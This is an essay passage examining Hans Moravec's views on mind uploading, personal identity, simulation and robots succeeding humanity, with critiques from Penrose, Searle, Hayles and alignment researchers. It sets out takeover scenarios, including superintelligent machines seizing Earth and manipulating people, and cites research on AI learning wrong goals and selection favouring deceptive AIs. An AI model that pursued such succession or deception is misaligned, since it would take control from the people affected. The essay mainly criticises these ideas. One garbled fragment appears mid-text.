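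Hilary Putnam and Searle raised another, more damaging objection. If a mind exists wherever a physical pattern can be interpreted as one, then under a sufficiently elaborate interpretation, the jostling particles of a rock contain minds too. Moravec accepted this and said that such interpretations are too complex for anyone to use, so the minds in rocks can't affect us. But if minds exist in this way, it is hard to say what the operation achieves, since some rock already contains the patient. Moravec would presumably answer that the surgeon keeps the patient within reach of family and friends, which is a good reason for the family to want the operation but a weaker one for the patient.

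### Can a computer do what a brain does?

Penrose suspected that Searle was wrong to allow that a computer could in principle simulate everything a brain does. In a summary of his book *The Emperor's New Mind*, Penrose (1990) argued that the laws of physics could allow processes that no computer can properly simulate, probably in an area that physicists do not yet understand. If conscious thought depends on such a process, the surgeon's program for the first layer will never match the tissue.

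Penrose's main argument comes from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any computer program that certifies mathematical proofs and never makes a mistake, Gödel's method produces a mathematical statement that amounts to "this program cannot certify this statement". If the program certified it, the statement would be false and the program would have made a mistake. So the program can't certify it, which makes the statement true. People can follow this reasoning and see that the statement is true, so Penrose concludes that they can do something the program can't. Since the same holds for every such program, he argues that human mathematicians can't be running one.

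The Library and Information Technology Association printed a *Letter from Moravec to Penrose* in 1992. *Roger Penrose's Gravitonic Brains* (Moravec, 1995) reviewed Penrose's next book as a comic dialogue between Penrose and a patient robot. The robot says it can see the truth of the statement as easily as Penrose can, by using a proof system separate from the one the statement is about. Penrose answers that the robot must then have a troublesome statement of its own. The robot replies that Penrose has one too: "Penrose must err to believe this sentence." If Penrose believes it, he is in error, so everyone else can safely agree that it is true.

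This is loose logic, and the fictional Penrose rightly objects that an English sentence about believing isn't a statement of arithmetic. The joke's serious point is that Gödel's reasoning applies only to a system that makes no mistakes. Human mathematicians make mistakes, and the robot suggests that they manage to hold contradictory beliefs by keeping them apart. To show that people surpass every program, Penrose would have to show that human mathematical reasoning is free of error and that people can know it is. He assumed something close to this in an idealised form, but did not persuade most logicians.

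Readers of Penrose's 1990 review discussed how to test his claim. In a Usenet discussion continued by Lovejoy (1990) in *Re: Review of Penrose's review of Moravec*, another contributor observed that Penrose, unlike Searle, had made a testable claim: "if we can build 'em smart, he's wrong". Neal (1990), in *Re: Another letter to the New York Review*, described what would show that Penrose was right. Mathematicians have proved that no program can solve every case of the word problem for semigroups, which asks whether given rules can turn one string of symbols into another. Neal argued that if Penrose could answer case after case correctly in a reasonable time, people would have to conclude that his brain was doing something no computer can.

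Nobody has demonstrated such an ability. Computers have proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and this is strong evidence against Penrose's prediction that they would never achieve genuine insight. He could say that they find proofs without understanding them, but then his claim would be as untestable as Searle's. The proofs show that computation is enough to produce mathematics of this quality, though brains may still work some other way.

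### Pattern, body and the problem of two copies

Even if the simulation is conscious, it might be somebody else. In the 1986 essay, Moravec named two views of personal identity. On the body-identity view, a person is the stuff of a particular body and survives only as long as that stuff continues. On the pattern-identity view, which he held, a person is the pattern and process in the head and body, whatever carries it: "If the process is preserved, I am preserved. The rest is mere jelly."

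Moravec explains the difference with a matter transmitter. The machine scans a traveller, taking the body apart atom by atom, and a receiver elsewhere builds a duplicate from local atoms. A believer in body-identity thinks this kills the traveller, but Moravec thinks the traveller simply moves to a new body. On his view the slow, layer-by-layer surgery is therefore unnecessary, and he offers "the squeamish" a single scan and a new body made while they wait. The surgery persuades people because they stay awake and lose only a little tissue at a time, but Moravec's view implies that neither matters.

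The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a similar machine that sends its passengers to Mars. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, found in an informal survey that most of his students and friends would refuse to use it. He then asked people to suppose that they would have a massive stroke that night, which would destroy many of their memories and much of their intelligence. Aliens could make a replica of them with healthy arteries, but only the original or the replica could live. Most people he asked chose the replica. They evidently care more about their memories and character than about their original atoms, though Walker accepts that this does not make the replica the same individual. He compares a person to a play by Shakespeare, which survives in a faithful copy even if the manuscript is lost. He argues that uploading preserves the person in the way a copy preserves the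 play, but loses the equivalent of the manuscript.

Pattern-identity gets into difficulty when there are two receivers. Call the traveller A and the people who step out B and C. If A is the same person as B, and A is the same person as C, then B and C must be the same person as each other:

A = B and A = C, therefore B = C

But B and C are in different rooms, and one can die while the other lives. So at least one of them isn't A, and since the machine treated them alike, there is no reason to pick one over the other as A.

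Moravec replied that a person is like a message. The sentence "I am not jelly" remains one message however many books contain it, and in the same way two new copies of a person are one person in two bodies. Once they start living, they diverge and become two people. On this view, killing one copy the instant it arrives kills nobody, but killing it a year later murders "a unique human being". He admitted that the point at which one person becomes two is about as hard to determine as the point at which a fetus becomes a person.

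This deals only with the moment of arrival, not the following year, when by Moravec's own account there are two people and they can't both be A. It is also implausible that A has died. If either receiver had been switched off, Moravec would say that A had survived in the other, and the fact that both worked can hardly mean that A died.

Parfit's solution, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), is to give up the assumption that survival has to involve identity. He argues that what people have reason to care about is being connected in the right way, by memory, intention and character, to someone in the future. A is connected in this way to both B and C, so A has what matters in survival twice over, although neither B nor C is strictly A.

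Moravec can do without Parfit's solution for a single transfer with no duplicates, but he needs it, or something very like it, for the copies and backups he counts among the main benefits of uploading. He came close to adopting it when he wrote that if you die in an accident after making a backup, "most of you would be saved". Parfit's connections come in degrees, so a person can be mostly saved in that sense, whereas identity is all or nothing. Yet in the same essay Moravec insisted that a faithful copy is exactly as good as the original, and that fear of death with a recent backup in store is only an instinct left over from when people had one copy. The original would still die, however, and may not find this much comfort.

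### Minds and bodies

The literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles begins *How We Became Posthuman* (1999) with the robot surgeon, and describes Moravec's dream as her nightmare. She asks how anyone came to believe that a mind could leave its body and remain the same, and traces the belief to engineers and scientists in the 1940s and 1950s who defined information without reference to the material that carries it. This simplification was useful for designing telephone systems, but later writers treated it as a fact about the world and applied it to people. Hayles argues that information always exists in some material form, and that the form matters. In her view, human thought developed with human bodies, so copying only the information leaves out part of what made the thought human.

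Moravec had gone some way towards this position himself. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec (1992) argues that an uploaded mind would need at least a simulated body to stay sane, because people in sensory deprivation tanks begin to hallucinate after about twelve hours. He estimated that the body and its surroundings would take a thousand times as much storage as the brain. He compared an uploaded human among programs built for life in a computer to a diver in a heavy suit among dolphins. To compete, he expected people to discard the simulated body and then replace parts of their thinking with better programs, until what remained was "in no sense" human any longer.

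So Moravec agreed that the body matters to a human mind, but he thought a simulated body would be enough. Whether it would be depends partly on how much of the body has to be copied. The surgeon stops at the brainstem and discards the rest, including the glands and the gut, which constantly affect mood and appetite. But Moravec can add these to the simulation if they turn out to matter. Hayles has a stronger case against how easily he does without the body afterwards, and the essay itself largely supports her on this.

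### Merged minds and the resurrected dead

If a person is a pattern, Moravec imagines, uploaded people could think a thousand times faster, with time to read a whole book on etiquette during an awkward moment. They would have to make themselves less easily bored and enlarge their memories, since a month would feel like most of a century. They could send copies on expeditions and merge the memories afterwards, labelling each with the body it came from. They could also merge selected memories with other people's. Because other people will usually know more about any given subject, he expects that in the long run "you will remember mostly other people's experiences".

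Moravec offered pattern-identity as a way for you, personally, to live on, so it is odd that within a few pages he dissolves the pattern into a common pool. He recognized the problem, and concluded in the 1986 essay that personal death "is not banished", though it is less troubling because people can be drawn out of the pool again. He also thought that anything immortal must keep changing to survive competition, until nothing of its original self is left.

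The book also proposes bringing back the dead. Physicists can calculate where a planet was a thousand years ago by running the equations of motion backwards. Moravec suggests that future computers could do the same for everything on Earth, recover the exact state of people long dead, and start them up again. He thinks "it might be fun" to resurrect everybody in this way, a remark Penrose quotes with some horror in his review.

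Penrose called the idea "a total misconception", because no increase in computing power would make it possible and nobody could measure the present state of the world accurately enough. A small error in measuring a planet's position stays small for a long time because the orbit is regular, but errors in turbulent air grow rapidly. If an error doubles at regular intervals, each interval further back requires one more binary digit of accuracy in every measurement, and a century contains a great many such intervals. Some of the evidence is also permanently out of reach, because light that left Earth in 1800 is now more than 220 light years away and nothing can catch up with it.

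A future computer could still make a plausible person who fits the surviving letters and portraits. But by Moravec's standard, a person is an exact pattern, so someone who merely fits the records would be a new person rather than a resurrected one.

### Life inside a computation

The book also has a story about the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented. The game runs on a grid of square cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three comes to life, and all other cells die or stay dead. These rules produce surprisingly complicated behaviour, and mathematicians have shown that a large enough pattern can carry out any computation. Moravec imagines creatures that evolve in a vast game, become intelligent, contact the person running it, and eventually escape into our world. According to ^z,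 the book's last chapter also describes Hashlife, Bill Gosper's method for running the game extremely fast, and then applies the idea to our universe.

This idea follows from Moravec's premises, although Penrose ranked it among the book's wilder fantasies. If the right computation is enough for a mind, and the game can carry out any computation, then the game could contain minds. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt the premise, and therefore to doubt that the surgeon's computer could contain a mind.

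This raises the question of whether we are such creatures ourselves. In the 1992 essay, Moravec argues that future minds will be so powerful that even if they spend a tiny fraction of their effort on the human past, they will replay our whole history many times, often with changes. He concludes that the present moment "almost certainly" belongs to one of these replays. He put it more simply to Platt in 1995, saying that the original world exists at most once and the copies any number of times, so we are much more likely to be in a copy.

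Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* turned this into a careful argument with a weaker conclusion. Let *f* be the fraction of civilisations like ours that survive to become able to simulate their ancestors, and let *N* be the average number of such simulations that each of these civilisations runs. If each simulation contains about as many people as the original history, the fraction of all people with experiences like ours who are simulated is:

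*fN* / (*fN* + 1)

If one civilisation in a hundred gets that far and each runs a thousand simulations, *fN* is 10 and about 91% of such people are simulated. The fraction is small only if almost no civilisation gets that far or those that do run hardly any simulations. Bostrom concluded that either one of these is true or we are almost certainly simulated, and he did not claim to know which. Moravec had assumed that our descendants would survive and take an interest in us, which left only the last possibility. Bostrom also borrowed the retina calculation to estimate how much computing the simulations would take.

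Both arguments require simulated people to be conscious. If Searle is right that ordinary simulations contain no experience, then anyone who has experiences can be sure they are not living in one.

### How far brain emulation has come

No surgeon, robot or human, can yet carry out the operation's first step. The American research project MICrONS, which published its results in *Nature* in April 2025, has come closest in an animal. The researchers recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the mouse watched videos. They then killed the mouse, cut a cubic millimetre of the same tissue into more than 25,000 slices, photographed these with electron microscopes, and used AI to trace about 500 million connections. Moravec's surgeon records both activity and wiring at once, from a patient who is awake. A human brain is also more than a million times larger than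 the piece they mapped.

Whole brains can be mapped only in much smaller animals. In 2024 the FlyWire project published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons. Philip Shiu and colleagues used it to build a simulation in which every neuron follows the same simple electrical rule. The simulation correctly predicted many of the neurons involved when a fly tastes sugar and begins to feed. This result is encouraging for Moravec, because the model left out most of what distinguishes one neuron from another. But it reproduced only a few reflexes, not the full range of a fly's behavior or what a particular fly has learned.

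The roundworm *C. elegans* suggests that a wiring diagram alone is not enough to reproduce an animal's behaviour. Biologists published a nearly complete diagram of the worm's 302 neurons in 1986, the year of Moravec's essay, but by 2025 nobody had used it to reproduce the worm's full behaviour. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but it contains little information about how strongly they affect each other or how chemicals drifting between them change those effects.

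The pushbutton is even further off. Neuralink's brain implant, which a patient first received in January 2024, has 1,024 electrodes, while a human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Moravec expected the bedside computer to be the hard part, but machines with the speed he called for are now common, and the robot surgeon's hand still doesn't exist.

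## Robots as humanity's heirs

Moravec's forecast for humanity does not depend on the robot surgeon. He expected intelligent machines to take over from people whether or not anyone's mind went with them, and he thought people should be glad about it. Put in steps, the argument in the book and his articles runs roughly like this:

1. Culture, meaning everything people learn from each other rather than inherit in their genes, already evolves much faster than genes do.
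2. Intelligent machines will be able to carry on that culture without human bodies.
3. Competition will favour the machines over people.
4. The machines will be humanity's descendants in the ways that matter.
5. So when they replace people, humanity will have left an inheritance, and nobody should count it as a loss.

Someone could accept the claims about culture, machines and competition and be horrified by them. Moravec's approval depends on the claim about descent.

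Few people would dispute that culture changes faster than genes. Moravec points out that engineers now rediscover in years techniques that biological evolution took millions of years to find. More recently, Timothy Waring and Zachary Wood argued in the journal *BioScience* that culture is overtaking genetics as the main force in human evolution, according to the University of Maine's *Culture is driving a major shift in human evolution, new theory proposes*. But they were describing how people adapt through their culture, and Moravec's argument also requires that culture be able to continue without people.

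Moravec thought machines would displace people once they could manage their own maintenance, reproduction and improvement. He called this a "new genetic takeover", after the chemist Graham Cairns-Smith's theory that the first living things were clay crystals and that genes began as their accessories and later displaced them. In Moravec's version, people are in the position of the clay and machines in the position of the genes. Machines in 2026 do a growing share of the work of improving their own software, but they still can't mine ore, build a chip factory or repair a power station without people.

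Moravec argued most clearly in his 1976 essay that machines would outcompete people. Even machines no cleverer than people would be cheaper to make and keep, would work without tiring, and could operate in space without air or gravity. They could also engineer their own successors. He therefore expected the human part of any mixed society to become "a parasitic drag" and the ratio of people to machines to approach zero.

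However, the ratio of people to machines can approach zero without anyone dying. If the number of machines doubles every year and the number of people doubles every fifty years, then after twenty years there are about a million times as many machines and 1.3 times as many people. The ratio has fallen by a factor of about 800,000, even though the population has grown. Faster growth of machines makes people a tiny minority, but it eliminates them only if the machines also compete for resources people use, such as land or sunlight.

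### Why people could not keep up

Moravec considered whether people could keep up with robots by redesigning their own genes. He thought they could not, because their bodies would still be made of protein, which is stable only in a narrow range of temperature and pressure, and their neurons would still switch less than a thousand times a second. In his view, a genetically engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot", handicapped because DNA had to direct its construction.

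Moravec took partnership between people and machines more seriously. He predicted that computers would change from tools into partners, and that the partnership would become a symbiosis with no clear boundary between the natural and the artificial. But he believed it would "matter little in the long run" whether people were part of the evolving intelligences. Chess supports his view so far. For some years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, a person working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but programs have since improved so much that the human partner adds almost nothing.

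Uploading was Moravec's answer for individuals, and in 1976 he introduced it as a possibility "for the egomaniacs among us". He later wrote that a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it listening to superior machines describe their discoveries in baby talk. An uploaded person could take part in those discoveries. But Moravec also thought such a person would have to replace one human trait after another to stay competitive, so the eventual heirs would still not be human.

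### Evolution inside computers

The book's later chapters are about evolution that nobody directs. A computer virus is code that copies itself into other programs and travels with them between machines. According to Penrose's summary of the book in The New York Review of Books, viruses had already started an arms race between the people who write them and the people who write "antibodies" against them. Moravec also considered mutation, remarking that "the fun has just begun". If copying errors produced variants, and the variants that spread best became common, viruses could evolve without a programmer.

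On 2 November 1988, a few weeks after Harvard published *Mind Children*, a graduate student named Robert Morris released a program that copied itself across the early internet. Morris apparently meant it to spread quietly, but it infected the same machines repeatedly and made thousands of them unusable. He lost control of it within hours, even though the program did not evolve.

A little later, the biologist Thomas Ray showed that programs can evolve much as Moravec supposed. His program Tierra ran short self-copying programs inside a simulated computer that made occasional errors. Ray started with a single program of 80 instructions. Parasites of 45 instructions soon appeared, which had lost the code for copying themselves and used their neighbours' code instead. But Ray had to invent a machine language in which a random change often leaves a program that works. On an ordinary computer a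 random change usually breaks the program, and computer viruses outside the laboratory have changed mainly because people rewrote them. A program intelligent enough to rewrite itself would not need copying errors to evolve.

Penrose found it "almost inconceivable" that anyone could trust such a process. He observed that natural selection in biology has been operating for billions of years. This comparison gives biology too much credit, since nearly every species that ever lived has gone extinct.

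### Messages that infect civilisations

Moravec also used self-copying information to suggest why astronomers have never heard from another civilisation. Predators might destroy any young civilisation that gives itself away, though a predator advanced enough to do this would seem to have little to gain from such primitive prey. Moravec proposed that the predators may be "simply helpless bits of data" that drift between galaxies or lie inscribed on rocks for millions of years. A young civilisation finds one of these messages and naively follows its instructions. The message then uses the civilisation's technology to make and send out enormous numbers of copies, destroying its host in the process.

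In a later paper on the catastrophic risks of searching for alien signals, Alexey Turchin compares this strategy to a digger wasp's and calls it "horrible, but plausible". Hippke (2018), in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*, argues that people who need a computer to understand a message cannot be certain they have made it safe. He adds that a malicious message would cost its senders less than battleships.

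The idea is a problematic explanation of the silence, though, because every infected civilisation sends out vast numbers of copies before it dies. The more often this happens, the more messages there should be to find, but decades of searching have found none.

Moravec's hopes for our future make it harder to explain why we have not heard from other civilisations. In the 1989 article, the minds of people, machines and large-brained animals merge into a civilisation that spreads out from the sun, "converting nonlife into mind". If it meets another such civilisation, the two might negotiate a merger, which would require only a way of translating between their memories. Eventually the whole universe might become a single thinking entity. But if civilisations commonly did this, one of them would have had billions of years to reach us.

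A passage from Moravec's next book, printed in Blair's *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, explains that nobody would see an expanding civilisation's bubble coming because it travels as fast as any warning. The bubble records whatever it consumes, including "entire alien biospheres", whose inhabitants may carry on as simulations without noticing. This doesn't explain why we are still here, unless we are already inside the bubble. The simpler conclusion is that such civilisations are extremely rare or don't expand in this way.

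### From prediction to approval

In *Robot*, his 1998 sequel, Moravec writes that robots could quickly "displace us from existence". He is less alarmed by this than many people are, because he expects the robots to be "ourselves in more potent form". He thinks humanity should give them every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute".

Part of Moravec's case is that nobody can stop robots from replacing humanity. He told Platt in a 1995 *Wired* interview that people like himself are "like mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder". Even if this is true, it gives no reason to welcome the outcome. Moravec also didn't believe it consistently. The book ends by urging readers to guide evolution, which has been blind until now. If they can guide it, they can also ask whether it should lead to their replacement.

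Moravec also argued in 1976 that an asteroid, a deadly virus or an alien invasion will arrive sooner or later, and that more capable offspring will cope with it better, so holding them back is "an almost certain recipe for long term suicide". This is a good argument for having very capable machines, but a poor one for letting them replace us. People who have been replaced haven't survived either, and a machine that can deflect an asteroid can do so while people are still living on Earth.

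Moravec also pointed out that everyone dies anyway, and that the only immortality people can hope for lies in their children and their culture. Many parents find comfort in this, but they would find much less if they learned that their children would share none of their values. The argument therefore depends on what the machines will value.

### Will the heirs share human values?

In *Robot*, Moravec says that intelligent machines will "learn our skills, and share our goals and values". He gave Platt much the same reason, that robots will learn everything they know from people and that their goals will imitate ours.

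Moravec's own plans for controlling robots count against the idea that they would acquire human values just because humans built them. In his essay *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) observes that it takes force and indoctrination to enslave a human being, whereas "a robot can be constructed to enjoy the role". If engineers can build a mind that enjoys being enslaved, then robots will have whatever values their makers manage to give them.

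In the essay's imagined future, robots run all the companies, and everyone lives on a pension funded by taxing those companies. Voters decide what laws to build into the companies' basic motives, including human rights and limits on monopoly. These laws are an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. Law-abiding companies join forces against any that go wrong. A person who wants to become a powerful robot must give up legal status as a human being and leave Earth, but receives a severance payment to start a home in space.

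This arrangement depends on the voters, but in the same essay Moravec predicts that companies competing for customers will build detailed models of human psychology and manipulate people "like adults redirecting toddlers". He doesn't explain how people manipulated in this way could write sound laws for those companies.

Platt pressed Moravec on whether the companies would look for loopholes. Moravec proposed police provisions, and Platt objected that these were a second set of rules to deal with robots that broke the first. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people designed the machines and the corporate laws, and called this work "the most important thing humanity ever does". That is surprising from someone who compares people to mosquitoes on a boulder. It also fits badly with the idea that values pass naturally from parent to child, because then the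 laws would hardly need such careful work.

Moravec forecast that this arrangement would fail. A company on Earth goes bankrupt and leaves its research division running in space with no one in charge, and the division becomes "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". Its descendants compete for matter and sunlight, grow outward and eventually seek to take over the Earth. Moravec told Platt that "the takeover will be swift and painless", because people would not understand what had happened to them. *Mind Children* described a gentler end, in which humanity fades away like an aged parent whose children have looked after it. In the interview, machines that are strangers to humanity bring about the end, and their built-in laws have long since stopped mattering. Moravec gave his forecast as a whole at least a 50% chance of coming true.

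Moravec still expected the wild machines to be decent. They would live very long and remember billions of others, so a reputation for honesty would be valuable to them, and he asks "why choose to become a psychopath?" But reputation gives them a reason to treat well only those who can trade with them, punish them or tell others how they were treated, so it would give little protection to people who can do none of these. According to the same essay, entities that fall behind their neighbours are likely to be eaten, and this may be the routine fate of humans who stay too long on Earth before joining the machines. The machines' deepest principles would also change by natural selection, which favours whatever spreads.

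Researchers in AI alignment, who work on getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, mostly reject the assumption that robots descended from humanity would automatically share its values. Bostrom argued in 2012 that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, so a machine wouldn't come to care about people just by becoming more intelligent. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that human values have many parts and that losing even one could ruin the future. His example was boredom, which Moravec's uploaded people reduce in themselves when they begin their new lives. Yudkowsky suggested that minds that had everything else people value, but didn't mind repetition, might find the single best experience and replay it forever.

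Experiments show that a machine can learn the wrong goal even when its training rewards the right one. Lauro Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained an AI agent on a video game that rewarded it for getting a coin at the right-hand end of each level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. It had played perfectly during training, and nobody could have told from its play then that it had learned to go right instead of to get the coin.

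Dan Hendrycks accepts much of what Moravec says about competition but reaches the opposite conclusion. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that companies and armies will be pressed to give control to whichever AI systems compete best, and that this will favour selfish and deceptive ones. If he is right, competition erodes the values that were supposed to make the succession acceptable.

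Language models support Moravec's argument better than the robots he had in mind. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they are products of culture, and they can discuss kindness or justice about as well as most people can. But that writing contains human vices too, and a model trained only to predict it will continue a swindler's letter as readily as a doctor's. Companies have to train the models further to make them behave well, with imperfect results, so machines have so far inherited a good knowledge of human values much more reliably than the values themselves.

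### *Mein Kampf* and the children

Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist who had left Nazi Germany as a boy, complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Platt reports the remark but not Weizenbaum's reasoning. The comparison is unfair to Moravec's intentions, because Moravec hated nobody, wanted people to live in comfort and expected them to choose robots freely in the market. But in both books competition decides who should inherit the Earth, and a reader can find that idea dangerous even when the author is cheerful.

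Penrose feared instead that machines could outperform people at everything and still experience nothing, which would be possible if Searle is right that running a program doesn't produce consciousness. People who handed over their authority and their bodies would then have left the planet to "insentient robots". Moravec's claim that robots would be humanity's heirs would fail even if the machines behaved exactly as their makers wished, because nobody would be there to enjoy the inheritance.

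When Platt mentioned humanity's demise, Moravec said he didn't consider it one. He saw the robots as humanity's continuation, and thought they would no more make people extinct than children make their parents extinct. This reply, his best known, depends on the comparison with ordinary children. Children don't cause their parents' deaths, which would come anyway. They also have human bodies and feelings, so parents can be fairly sure, without designing anything, that their grandchildren will laugh, grieve and fall in love. People still exist after the parents die. In Moravec's forecast, the machines take the Earth from living people, and no human children follow.

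### Succession in 2026

The idea still has defenders, including Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from reward. In his 2023 talk *AI Succession*, he argued that people should prepare for succession rather than resist it. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave four reasons to expect it: no one is in charge of humanity, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they won't stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will in time gain resources and power. His argument for welcoming succession, like Moravec's, relies on regarding the machines as offspring, and he thinks people can choose whether to see them that way.

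Robin Hanson, who questioned Moravec's account of AI progress in 1998, has since adopted the phrase "mind children" for AI and defended its use. He points out that the values of our biological descendants will change too. People in the distant past would dislike many modern values, and we would probably dislike those of the distant future, even without machines. He argues that anyone who objects to AI because its values may drift should therefore also object to our great-great-grandchildren. This is a fair challenge to people who want human values to stay exactly as they are. But human values have so far drifted among people with much the same needs and emotions, and machines could start with different ones.

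Some people in Silicon Valley now talk about the change as though it were settled. *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?*, a *Guardian* article (Spinney, 2026), describes a dinner where the host told a group of AI workers that they were the last generation who would need to think about having children biologically. He thought they were lucky to live when people could upload their minds instead.

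In November 2026, the heads of AI companies argued about the narrower question of whether people should hand decisions to superintelligent AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, the maker of Claude, think humanity will do so and in many cases should. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026), Alexandr Wang of Meta warned against a "handover" of society, and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against losing "agency and control". Neither man named Anthropic, which competes with both their companies.

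Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Axios had also cited his earlier remarks about giving AI life-critical decisions. The Straits Times noted that he did not address those remarks. Axios stood by its report.

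None of the three executives argued in public for Moravec's conclusion. In his defence, Amodei distinguishes between letting AI govern, which he opposes, and letting it do particular tasks. In an Axios follow-up reprinted by Ya Libnan as *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), he says that more freedom for AI is often desirable and would save many lives in tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug and writing software from start to finish.

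Moravec's forecast is a reason to doubt that the distinction will hold by itself. In the future he described to Platt, machines take over a company's assembly lines first, then its bookkeeping, product design and planning, and finally its management. Each of these is a task, and no one votes to let machines run the economy. Amodei partly allows for this, since he also said it may make sense to limit AI's ability to develop more powerful systems on its own. In Moravec's argument, this ability lets culture continue without people. Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September and is speeding up work on the next model.
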